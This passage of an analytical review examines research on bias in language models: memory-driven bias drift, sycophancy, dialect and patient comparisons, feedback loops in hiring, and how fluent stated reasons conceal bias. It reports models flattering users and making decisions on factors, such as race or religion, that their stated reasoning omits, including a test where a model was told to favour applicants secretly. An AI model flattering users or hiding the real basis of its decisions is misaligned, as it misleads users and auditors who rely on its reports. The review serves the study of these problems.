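$$\text{spread} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_k-\bar{s})^2},$$

where $K$ is the number of groups, $s_k$ is the average score for group $k$, and $\bar{s}$ is the mean of those averages. With two groups, the spread is half the gap between them.

Ma and colleagues report that the spread grew in large open-weight models and stayed nearly flat in closed ones such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, but their own figures are less clear-cut. The table shows the increase for two models and three memory systems after 80 questions, 30% of which contained prejudice.

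| Memory system | DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | Claude Haiku 3 (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 5.65 | 0.72 |
| LangMem | 2.31 | 2.43 |
| Letta | 1.72 | 0.23 |

With LangMem, the closed model drifted slightly more than the open one. For DeepSeek, the increase varied more than threefold depending on the memory system, so an audit of a model without its memory system could miss much of the problem. With two groups, an increase of 5.65 would mean a gap about 11 points wider, enough to change many hiring decisions.

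Prejudice about one characteristic also affected judgments about others. For instance, stories that portrayed poor people as unreliable often coincided with harsher treatment of racial minorities in hiring. Ma and colleagues found that bias increased in 70.19% of such pairings. But they counted increases of any size, and random variation alone would produce an increase in about half of the pairings. Stories about age often reduced the other biases.

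This is good evidence that a user who repeatedly expresses prejudice can affect a model's judgment of third parties. It is weaker evidence about ordinary users, who probably do not express a prejudice in nearly a third of their requests.

### Repeated chances and real growth

A model's bias can also vary within a single conversation, even when the user makes no prejudiced remarks. In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play a user whose questions touched on a stereotype without stating it, adapting each question to the previous reply. The share of biased replies did not rise consistently from turn to turn. A model often gave a biased reply, then an unbiased one, and in 4.58% to 10% of conversations bias returned after it had gone away.

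Hida and colleagues nevertheless report more bias in conversations than in single questions, and conclude that single questions can understate it. But they compared the chance of at least one biased reply in five with the chance that one reply is biased. If each reply has an independent chance $q$ of being biased, the chance of at least one in five is

$$1-(1-q)^5.$$

The table shows the results of this formula for three of the six models. The last column shows the average of the results from two sets of instructions for the simulated user.

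| Model | Biased reply to a single question | Predicted for five independent replies | Conversations with bias within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 3.33% | 15.6% | 20.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4.17% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.92% | 49.9% | 18.3% |

Repeated chances to give a biased reply account for the whole difference in Llama and most of it in Gemma. Qwen had far fewer biased conversations than the formula predicts, perhaps because the same few stereotypes caused most of its biased replies. The single questions also asked about the stereotypes directly, which makes the comparison even less exact.

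The same arithmetic applies to bias that first appears late. Between 7.92% and 11.25% of conversations had their first biased reply in turns six to ten. If the chance of a biased reply had stayed constant throughout a conversation, the figure would have been roughly 10% to 19% for these three models. Longer tests are still useful, because a user who talks to a chatbot for longer is more likely to see a biased reply. But these tests do not show that the conversation makes the model more biased.

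In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) studied errors of reasoning, such as underestimating how long a task will take, rather than bias against social groups. They compared single decisions that eight models made with no earlier message from the user, after a neutral message, and after a message that showed one of these errors. Compared with no message, the biased message increased the models' own errors in six of the eight.

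The neutral message did so in seven. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average bias score was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. The change can be split in two:

$$\underbrace{+0.051}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{+0.086}_{\text{any message}} \; \underbrace{-\,0.035}_{\text{biased content}}.$$

Biased content lowered the score relative to a neutral message in six models, although the change was not significant in one of them. A message showing one error was no more likely to induce that error than others, so users did not pass on their particular errors. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the main exception, a neutral message lowered the score by 0.101 and biased content raised it by 0.037.

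Without the neutral message, the increase would have seemed to come from the user's errors, when it came from having any earlier conversation at all. Jain and colleagues found similar evidence using artificial conversations. Both results suggest that testing a model without any earlier conversation is a poor way to predict how it behaves in one. Weerasekara and colleagues tested only one exchange, so their results cannot show whether the effect grows over a longer conversation.

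Of these experiments, only the one with long-term memory found bias that grew over time, and there the users kept adding prejudice.

### When relational effects become group disparities

A model that flatters everyone equally has a fault, but not one that favours a group. Cheng et al., in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models were nearly 50% more sycophantic than people, with effects on what users went on to do, and that would be a problem even if every group received the same treatment. The earlier formula for the gap that topics create extends to any type of exchange $e$, and to a model that treats groups $A$ and $B$ differently:

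$$\text{gap} = \sum_e \big(p_A(e)-p_B(e)\big)\,y_B(e) + \sum_e p_A(e)\,\big(y_A(e)-y_B(e)\big),$$

where $p_A(e)$ is the share of group $A$'s exchanges that are of type $e$, and $y_A(e)$ is the group's average outcome after such an exchange. The first sum works as it did for topics, and the second adds any difference in how the model treats the same exchange.

A model can produce different outcomes for two groups simply because they use it differently. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another turn on a memory feature that raises the rate of unwarranted agreement by 45 percentage points, as memory profiles did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first group's rate would be 9 percentage points higher, even if the model treated everyone with the feature alike.

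Groups of users may also differ in what they tell a model. Suppose equally qualified men and women tell a chatbot what salary they expect, and the men's figures average $66,000 while the women's average $60,000. If the chatbot moves its recommendation halfway towards each user's figure, it would recommend $3,000 less to women on average without inferring anyone's sex. Having it recommend a salary before the user names one would remedy this.

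Technical skill could create a similar divide. In Klem and Peters's tests, consumer chatbots were generally more sycophantic than the same companies' APIs, with odds up to 7.56 times as high, enough to raise a rate of 20% to 65%. DeepSeek's verdicts on paired disputes showed the reverse. Klem and Peters point out that people with less technical skill mostly use the consumer versions and may therefore receive more flattery, but they did not compare groups of users. They also cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs, so most of the published evidence does not come from the products the public uses.

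Evidence is mixed on whether models flatter some groups more than others in the same exchange. *Intersectional Sycophancy* (Maltbie and Raval, 2026) tested this in 768 conversations with 128 fictional users of different races, ages, genders and levels of confidence. Hispanic users received the most sycophantic answers. The models also differed widely, with average sycophancy scores of 2.96 for GPT-5-nano and 1.74 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

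Jain and colleagues found no significant differences between groups of real students, but they compared students only by gender and politics, and 38 people are too few to rule out moderate differences. Their finding is therefore consistent with the result for Hispanic users. Tests with fictional users may also exaggerate the effect if the users' identities are unusually obvious, as explicit statements of identity did in tests of salary advice.

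Relational effects may harm people who are not users. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the user expressed prejudice, and the model gave lower scores to applicants and borrowers who had no part in the conversation. The hospital's résumé screener could likewise score overseas applicants lower after a recruiter complains about overseas staff.

Telling the model to stay neutral and ignore biased history helped only a little in that experiment. It worked better to have a second model check each stored memory and label any that seemed prejudiced before the chatbot used it. With another copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 as the checker, this reduced the growth in DeepSeek-V3.1's bias by 43% to 55%, depending on the memory system. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B was too weak to help reliably as a checker. The hospital could avoid the problem more simply by switching memory off and starting a new conversation for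 each applicant.

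## Relational effects of comparison and of the people who act on outputs

Starting a new conversation for each applicant prevents the recruiter's complaints from affecting the scores, but the hospital has one job to fill and must eventually choose between applicants. A model can give two applicants the same score when it assesses them separately and still choose the same one almost every time it compares them.

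### How equal scores can hide a preference

One reason is that scores are coarse. Suppose a model rates applicants from 1 to 5. Its underlying assessments average 4.1 for one applicant and 3.9 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 from one attempt to the next. Both round to 4 practically every time, so the applicants look equal. If a recruiter asks which is better, the chance that the model picks the first is

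$$\Phi\left(\frac{4.1-3.9}{0.1\times\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.92,$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The second applicant loses more than nine times in ten because of a difference too small to change either score.

In this example, the comparison only exposes a preference that the model already had, and scores with a decimal place would have exposed it too. But a comparison can also change the assessments. When a prompt contains two cover letters, the model can respond to the differences between them, and if both make the same points, the main difference may be the dialect. Testing the letters one at a time would not find a bias that arises this way, no matter how precise the scores were.

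### Two dialects side by side

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* reused Hofmann and colleagues' matched pairs of tweets in African American English and standard English. LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. They rated each tweet alone, and also rated both tweets of a pair together. The researchers measured the gap for each trait by

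$$d = \frac{\text{average of (standard English score} - \text{African American English score)}}{\text{standard deviation of those differences}}.$$

Even when rating tweets one at a time, all three models gave standard English higher scores on favourable traits and lower scores on unfavourable ones. When the models rated tweets side by side, DeepSeek-V3's gaps widened by an average of 51.78%. The gaps also widened on most traits for the other two models, but other versions of LLaMA did not show this consistently.

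The comparison seems to have widened the gaps between paired scores as well as exposing them. The rise in $d$ alone would not show this, because $d$ can rise when the differences become more uniform, which shrinks the denominator. But DeepSeek-V3's average absolute difference between paired scores also rose, which greater uniformity alone would not cause.

The study also found evidence of hidden preferences in single ratings. LLaMA-3.1-8B was typically about 1.9 times as likely to give a tweet a politeness score of 2 if the tweet was in African American English. The study lists this as an exception to the usual stereotype, but a low politeness score fits it.

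Naming the dialects in the prompt widened the side-by-side gaps further in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. These prompts named a way of writing rather than a group of people, so the result does not necessarily conflict with the favourable adjectives that Hofmann and colleagues found when they asked about African Americans directly.

The researchers then trained LLaMA-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English one. The gap between the versions shrank for half of the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but when it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. An employer who corrected and tested only a model's single scores could therefore make its rankings worse without noticing. Instructing the model to be fair reduced the side-by-side gaps, but the results varied with the wording and from run to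 run.

These experiments probably exaggerate how much dialect would affect a real shortlist. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, so they differed in little except dialect. Real applicants also differ in experience and qualifications.

### Choosing between two patients

Some tasks force a model to treat people differently. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write short profiles of two people in a medical setting. In one task, one patient was White and the other Black. The model then had to say which was more likely to be "adherent" (to follow medical advice) and which "resistant".

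Across 24 such topics, 66.4% of the valid answers followed the stereotype, compared with the 50% expected if there were no overall preference. The average scores correspond to about 70% for religion and 56% for socioeconomic status. On health insurance, GPT-4o leaned slightly against the stereotype. The researchers varied the order of the groups and of the labels, so a tendency to choose the first option cannot explain the results.

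The models had no option to call both patients adherent, and the researchers did not ask for separate ratings of each patient, so the experiment cannot show whether comparison increased the bias. At the researchers' request, the models also invented the patients they judged, so the bias may have entered when they wrote the profiles. In one example, GPT-4o called the Black patient resistant because he had "expressed distrust", a detail that Jia and colleagues describe as a hallucination. In a further test, the researchers changed the demographic labels in real, anonymised case reports, and they say that GPT-4o's recommendations showed bias 90% of the time. This test is closer to clinical practice, but it covers only one model.

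Jia and colleagues also conclude that models with stronger stereotyped word associations make more discriminatory decisions, but their results show the opposite. The odds ratios they report for gender, race and healthcare run from 0.055 to 0.166, and a ratio below 1 means that stronger associations went with fewer stereotyped decisions. They suggest that obvious stereotypes trigger the models' safety training, but accidentally reversing the coding of the answers would produce the same pattern. They reduced bias in the word associations by adding a fairness instruction and using a second model as reviewer, but did not test either remedy on the decisions.

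### Stories with a weaker character

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) had already seen a similar pattern in fiction. For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, they collected 500,000 short stories from five models in use in 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The prompts covered school, work and personal relationships and never mentioned race or gender. Half of them, such as a request for a story about an American student who excels in science, had no unequal roles. The other half required a dominant character and a subordinate one, such as a star student who mentors a struggling student.

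The table shows how often some common names appeared in the school stories.

| Name | No unequal roles | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

To compare groups, Shieh and colleagues divided a group's share of the subordinate characters by its share of the dominant ones:

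$$\text{subordination ratio} = \frac{P(\text{group} \mid \text{subordinate})}{P(\text{group} \mid \text{dominant})}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the group appears more often in the weaker role. Each combination of model, setting, race and gender has its own ratio. The ratio was above 1 in 104 of 120 combinations for Asian, Black, Latino, and Middle Eastern or North African characters, and in 1 of 30 for White characters. The exceptions included cases where PaLM 2 repeatedly named star students Amari, a mostly Black name.

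The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Latino boys in Claude 2.0's school stories had a ratio of 1,308.6, but a ratio can become very large when a group almost never appears in the dominant role. The name Ahmed never appeared as a star student, so its ratio would be infinite without a statistical correction. The researchers also used Florida voter records and Wikipedia to estimate race from first names, which are an imperfect guide to it.

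The wording of the prompts may have contributed. In the paper's examples, "American" describes only the dominant character, as in "an American star student who mentors a struggling student", so a model might have made the other character foreign for contrast. In one story, John helps Maria, who has just moved from Mexico, with her Spanish. Treating "American" as a cue for a White character is also a bias, but a different one from assuming that Latino students struggle.

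The experiment also does not isolate the effect of putting two characters together. The school prompts without unequal roles all specified a successful student, so they could not show how often the models would name a lone struggling student Maria. A prompt about a single struggling student would show whether the models associate the name with struggling itself or use it to contrast with the star student.

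A later extended abstract by Shieh and colleagues summarises the same study, so it is not a replication. The decisions about patients, which came from newer models, offer some support, although the prompts for those decisions named the groups. Applying the exact ratios to current models would require repeating the test on those models.

### From a summary to a purchase

A comparison inside a model affects people only if someone acts on the result. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested this step with product reviews in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. They chose neutral or negative reviews that a model had wrongly summarised as positive, and recruited 70 people to read either the originals or the summaries. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary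 and in 52% after reading an original. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, although the university describes it as "32% more likely".

The effect on price was much smaller. In a reply to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues report that people would pay 4.5% more after reading the misleading summaries. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* reports that participants chose between two makers of the same product, which may explain the contrast. A small change in how much someone values a kettle can decide which kettle they buy, just as a small difference in a model's assessments can decide which applicant ranks first.

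The result for purchases is less certain than the published test suggests. The researchers report a chi-squared value of 78 from 70 participants. When this statistic compares two choices in two groups, it cannot exceed the number of answers, so they must have counted several answers from each person as if they were independent.

The experiment also used unusually bad summaries. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), shows how often four models changed the tone of a product review.

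| Model | Any change in tone | Became positive | Positive became neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 3.8% | 21.2% |

If 4% of summaries are wrongly positive, and each raises purchases by 32 percentage points, the average increase over all products is only about 1.3 percentage points. Summaries that make positive reviews neutral could cancel some or all of that increase. An individual seller could still gain or lose a great deal.

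Two newer models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-4B, changed the tone of 26.5% and 27.8% of the reviews they summarized, so newer models are not necessarily more faithful. A peer reviewer objected that people also change the tone when they write summaries, and the researchers agreed that they had not compared the models with human writers. A shop deciding whether to replace human writers would need that comparison, but it isn't needed to determine whether a misleading summary can affect a buyer.

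The experiment did not involve differences between groups of people. If a model summarized applications from equally qualified men and women in different tones, the summaries could sway a recruiter in the same way, but testing this would require another experiment.

### When people and chatbots debate

People also influence the output they read. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had American adults debate GPT-4o for at least ten minutes on one of 50 controversial topics. The researchers instructed the chatbot to take the opposite side and gave one version personal details about the participant. A control group instead read an opposing statement and could search the web. The researchers compared opinions before and after on a five-point scale.

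| | Standard chatbot | Personalised chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Extra change in people's opinions, compared with the control group | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Change in the chatbot's position | 1.20 | 1.46 |

People influenced the chatbot more often than it influenced them. In 89 of the 166 debates, the two sides moved closer mainly because the chatbot changed its position, and in 36 mainly because the person did. The chatbot typically moved towards neutral without switching sides. The researchers had assigned it an opinion, so this measures how well it kept to its instructions under pressure. Failing to do so is closely related to sycophancy.

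The control group's ratings also moved, by an average of 0.75 points, and its members had also read an opposing argument. The experiment therefore shows only that a debate added little to that change, not that chatbots cannot change people's minds. The margin of error also allows for an extra change of nearly half a point. Jiang and colleagues report that personalisation increased the movement on both sides, but the differences between the two chatbots are small enough to be due to chance.

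Advice from a model can also improve people's decisions. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team gave 3,793 adults in the UK and the US four scenarios that tend to cause errors of judgment. One tested the decoy effect, in which adding an unattractive third option changes how people choose between the other two. Some participants had no AI advice, some could click to see it, some saw it automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The team found that AI could reduce these errors, but the effect depended on the AI's design and the type of error.

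### How a decision becomes data

A biased output can affect later decisions as well as the one it was produced for. Suppose the hospital's screener gives immigrant applicants low scores and a recruiter rejects some of them as a result. The hospital later trains a new screener on its hiring records, which include these rejections, and the new screener learns to score similar applicants low. The records do not correct the mistake, because the hospital never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

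A simple model shows how strong this loop could become. Let $g_n$ be the gap between two equally qualified groups in the scores of the $n$th screener. Recruiters have a bias of their own, $b$, and also pass on a share $h$ of the screener's gap. The next screener learns a share $c$ of the gap in the recruiters' decisions:

$$g_{n+1} = c\,(b + h\,g_n).$$

Suppose $b$ is 1 point, $h$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.9. The first screener learns from decisions that recruiters made without one, so its gap is 0.9 points. The next two have gaps of 1.31 and 1.49. The gap then levels off at

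$$\frac{c\,b}{1-c\,h} = \frac{0.9}{1-0.45} \approx 1.64.$$

The loop therefore makes the bias worse, but only up to a limit. The gap would grow indefinitely only if $c \times h$ were at least 1. If recruiters noticed the screener's bias and overcorrected for it, $h$ would be negative and the gap would settle below 0.9.

Researchers have measured parts of this loop in separate settings. The shopping experiment shows that an output can change a decision, but it does not give a value of $h$ for recruiters. Decisions often enter the record automatically, since employers record the hiring decision itself. The health-cost program shows that records of unequal treatment can lead a model to repeat the inequality, but people, not a language model, caused the original difference in spending. Isley and colleagues' experiment with biased admissions scores measures a quantity similar to $c$, about 0.91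 for ordinary embeddings.

None of these experiments followed the same decisions through the whole loop, so they show that the loop is possible but not how strong it is in practice. The hospital could measure its $h$ by hiding the scores for a random half of applicants and comparing the gaps in recruiters' decisions for the two halves. Training the next screener on practical test results instead of recruiters' decisions would weaken the loop.

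## Why fluent answers and stated reasons hide bias

A recruiter who noticed that the hospital's screener was marking down immigrants could correct for it before the bias entered the hiring records, but the screener's output makes the bias hard to notice. For example, it might score an applicant at 61 and explain that the résumé shows solid technical skills but limited experience with regulated laboratory procedures. That explanation is clear, relevant to the job and possibly true.

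The argument that fluent writing hides bias has three premises:

1. Readers take clear, confident prose as a sign of sound judgment.
2. A model's prose is just as clear when its decision is biased.
3. Each biased answer is plausible on its own.

If all three are true, people who read answers one at a time will not find the bias. The main reason is plausibility, because even a suspicious reader who ignored style would miss the bias in a plausible answer. Clear prose helps explain why most readers never become suspicious.

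### How readers respond to clear prose

People often assume that text is more likely to be true if it is easy to read. This habit can be useful when clear writing takes effort and knowledge, but *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that polished text no longer indicates either, because language models can produce it with almost no effort. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants found the AI-written text easier to read in about 70% of pairs.

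Readers also find such text more credible. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read original texts about artificial sweeteners and versions that AI models had passed along. Even when the original was deliberately cautious, they rated the passed-along versions 0.5 to 1.0 points higher on seven-point scales of qualities such as credibility and trustworthiness, but their intentions did not shift to match. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), many participants trusted the objectively worse of two responses when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on.

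Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether explanations help people spot errors. They asked 301 Americans to estimate the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o were correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, participants had more confidence in the correct one 54% of the time when they saw long explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. When they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was, they had more confidence in the correct one 57% of the time. The models themselves assigned a higher probability to the correct answer about 75% to 78% of the time.

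These models are old, but the result is mainly about readers. Readers became much less confident when a model wrote that it was unsure, so they were not ignoring the content.

Feedback can correct misplaced trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered hard questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had always argued for the correct answer, and for others, it had always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

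The researchers chose questions that people could rarely answer from their own knowledge, which probably increased their reliance on the chatbot. Recruiters are in a similar position because they get no feedback on the applicants they reject. Conversations with the chatbot were also much more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer, so the text itself added to the effect.

General distrust of AI does not help anyone to locate a bias. For example, a recruiter who discounts every score equally will still rank the applicants in the same order. Some readers already distrust AI. *Beyond "Made with AI"* cites experiments in which labelling headlines as AI-generated made people think them less accurate, even when they were true. Physicians in *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of diabetes advice, uniformly rejected AI as a clinical authority. The study warns that other users may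 fall for a "fluency illusion", in which well-structured language makes an answer seem more authoritative than its content justifies.

### What preference tuning does to style

In the FABLE experiments, less fluent requests got weaker answers that were still cleanly written. Preference tuning may help explain why a model can still write well when the content of its answers is worse.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how much style affects the models that score or compare answers. They used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more heavily formatted, fuller of jargon, vaguer or more flattering, changing as little else as possible. Four reward models and three general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, then chose between the versions. People judged 100 pairs for each feature.

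The models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their preferences differed from the majority of human judges' in 39.4% of cases. Reward models' preferences differed from people's more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on structure, because people also like lists.

The preference may begin with a slight lean towards these features in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the human raters who labelled that data chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one contained a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten answers, the features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Further training on examples that penalised these features cut the average disagreement between the models and people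 from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Vague language and jargon can hide bias because they make reasons harder to check. A recruiter can check "no experience with blood analysers" against the résumé, but "limited alignment with the role's operational requirements" could describe almost anyone.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. Several now penalised long answers, sometimes so strongly that they preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. But all five still preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a phrase to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

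Tuning a chatbot with these reward models would therefore tend to remove the expressions of doubt that Steyvers and colleagues found readers use. Neither study of reward models tested this by tuning a chatbot. The studies also didn't compare the writing in biased and unbiased decisions, so the best evidence on whether it differs comes from pairs of decisions.

### Answers that look fair until someone compares them

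Healey, Byrum and colleagues (2025), in *Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias*, describe how a team at Adobe learned to assess a model's written answers. The questions came from a bias benchmark of short scenarios about two people from different groups. Evaluators first graded each answer for qualities such as certainty and reasoning, but they needed extensive training to do this and often disagreed. They found single answers hard to judge, and bias was often easier to see when they compared two answers to the same scenario with the people swapped.

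In one scenario, a relative puts religious beliefs above same-sex marriage. The model wrote that a grandfather "does not value equal rights", but that "it appears that" a grandson does not. Either sentence would seem acceptable alone, but comparing them shows that the model expressed more certainty about the grandfather. The team replaced its long list of grades with a single question about whether the model answered equivalently when the names were reversed.

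This is a report of the team's experience, not an experiment that measured how many biases each method caught. Still, the method works because the bias in this example is a difference between two answers, and someone who reads only one of them cannot see it.

### Searching for factors that models do not cite

Many models write out their reasoning before they decide, but an auditor who reads it may still miss bias. Karvonen and Marks found that the reasoning of the models they tested never mentioned race or gender, even when these affected the decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues developed an automated search for such omissions in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026).

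They call a factor an unverbalized bias if changing it shifts a model's decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain, and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Dismissing a factor as irrelevant counts as citing it, but repeating it from the application does not. The definition doesn't require unfairness, so a reasonable criterion that a model doesn't mention would also qualify.

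The search works as follows:

1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and suggests factors that might influence a decision.
2. The program drops any factor that the tested model already cites in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.
3. A second language model writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. A third removes factors whose versions differ in other ways, which eliminated 42% of the candidates.
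4. The tested model decides on both versions of each application, in growing batches. The program drops factors that the model cites too often or that are unlikely to reach significance.

The statistical test uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. Let $D_+$ be the number of applications that the model accepted only with the factor, and $D_-$ the number that it accepted only without it. For $n$ pairs, the effect and the test statistic are

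$$\Delta = \frac{D_+ - D_-}{n}, \qquad z = \frac{D_+ - D_-}{\sqrt{D_+ + D_-}}.$$

If the factor made no difference, the changes would split about evenly between the two directions, as coin tosses do. McNemar's test, usually written with $z^2$, checks for a departure from that even split. The researchers also required stronger evidence when they tested more factors, because more tests produce more false alarms.

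The search for biases covered seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The models decided whether to interview 1,336 job applicants, approve 2,500 loans and admit 1,500 students.

In one loan application, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, even though the finances were identical. The stated reason for rejecting one version was that the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern, and the stated reason for approving the other was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. Over 2,500 inputs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

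A difference of 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 pairs is a net change of about 92 decisions. The reported probability of such a result by chance, about one in a million, implies that roughly 350 decisions changed in all, of which about 220 would have favoured the minority religion and 130 the majority one. The models' responses were partly random, so some decisions would have changed even if the two versions had been identical. The evidence of bias is therefore the imbalance across hundreds of changes, because any single pair of contradictory answers could be due to chance.

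The table shows three more pairs, each with the average effect of the same factor.

| Model and task | Change to the application | Reason for rejection | Reason for acceptance | Average effect | Factor cited when decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loan | "Caucasian" to "African American" | An income of $156,564 is suspicious for a janitor | The same income is strong | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
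| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admission | Male name and pronouns to female | An SAT score of 1130 is a serious obstacle | The same score may not reflect ability | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loan | Casual wording to formal | Borrowing for a holiday is a warning sign | Strong finances outweigh the purpose | 4.4 points | 2.4% |

A careful loan or admissions officer could have given any of these reasons. A lender has good reason to question a janitor's income of $156,564, and an auditor who saw only the rejection might praise the model for noticing it. The fault appears only when the model accepts the same income for someone else. These pairs support the claim that biased answers can be fluent and plausible, although the researchers did not rate the quality of the writing.

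Every detected gender effect favoured women, and every detected effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. These effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points. Other effects came from factors that a standard audit might omit. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers for an IT job that did not require Spanish, and both Gemma models favoured loan applications written in formal language.

A third of the published 95% confidence intervals include zero, which seems to conflict with the strict significance test. The researchers probably used a formula for two independent samples, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide. In a trial with known biases, they told Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants secretly. The search found 85% of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all those that the model stated openly.

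This kind of search can still miss factors that nobody thinks to suggest. Changing a name may also signal more than gender or race, so the researchers do not treat a detected factor as proof of discrimination.

### How much stated reasons are worth

The main argument against dismissing stated reasons is that models cite many of the factors under test. In the loan task, the search excluded about 97% of the factors suggested for QwQ-32B because the model cited them. Reading its reasoning would therefore reveal a good deal about what it considered.

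Arcuschin and colleagues also report that, where their results show no unverbalized bias, the model had cited the factor in 83% of cases. Their published tables do not support this figure, because only 40 of the 131 such entries (31%) list the factor as cited by the model. In the other 91, either the effect was not significant or the search had not suggested that factor for that model. The tables describe the cited factors as having significant effects, but the search drops many of them before testing their effects, so a citation does not establish that a factor had an effect.

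Citing a factor is also different from admitting its influence. Grok 4.1 Fast's responses contained far more discussion of demographic details than the other models' responses. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, however, its responses described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If race did affect the decision, that statement would be false, yet the search would count it as a citation and exclude the factor. Finding no unverbalized bias in Grok's admissions decisions is therefore not evidence that they were fair.

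Training a model to reason at length may not solve the problem. QwQ-32B, which had such training, cited nearly the same share of factors in the loan task as a similar model without it, and the two models had the same number of unverbalized biases.

Stated reasons give auditors better evidence of bias than of its absence. A rejection that cites an applicant's religion deserves investigation, but a thousand rejections that never mention religion do not show that it had no effect. In the religion example, about 14% of decisions changed, and the model cited religion in about an eighth of those. An auditor who read both versions of 100 applications would therefore find only about two in which the decision changed and the model cited religion. In ordinary use, each application has only one version, so the auditor could not tell which decisions would have changed.

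Auditors can detect bias more reliably by counting decisions than by reading them, and matched pairs of applications reduce the number they need. Suppose a lender approves half of all applications. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.7-percentage-point gap in approval rates at the usual 5% threshold, an auditor would need about 2,900 separate applications from each group. If the auditor could instead submit two versions of each application, differing only in the applicant's group, and the two versions received different decisions in 14% of pairs, about 800 pairs would be enough.

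Auditors might instead have another model read the explanations, but models can be poor readers too. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without well-written explanations. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and in one they made the judges less likely to flag forecasts based on abnormal data. Lukassen and colleagues also report that explanations raised the judges' confidence, and that uninformative control text had a similar effect. The increase was not consistent. In one task, adding explanations to the full data raised average confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which was not significant.

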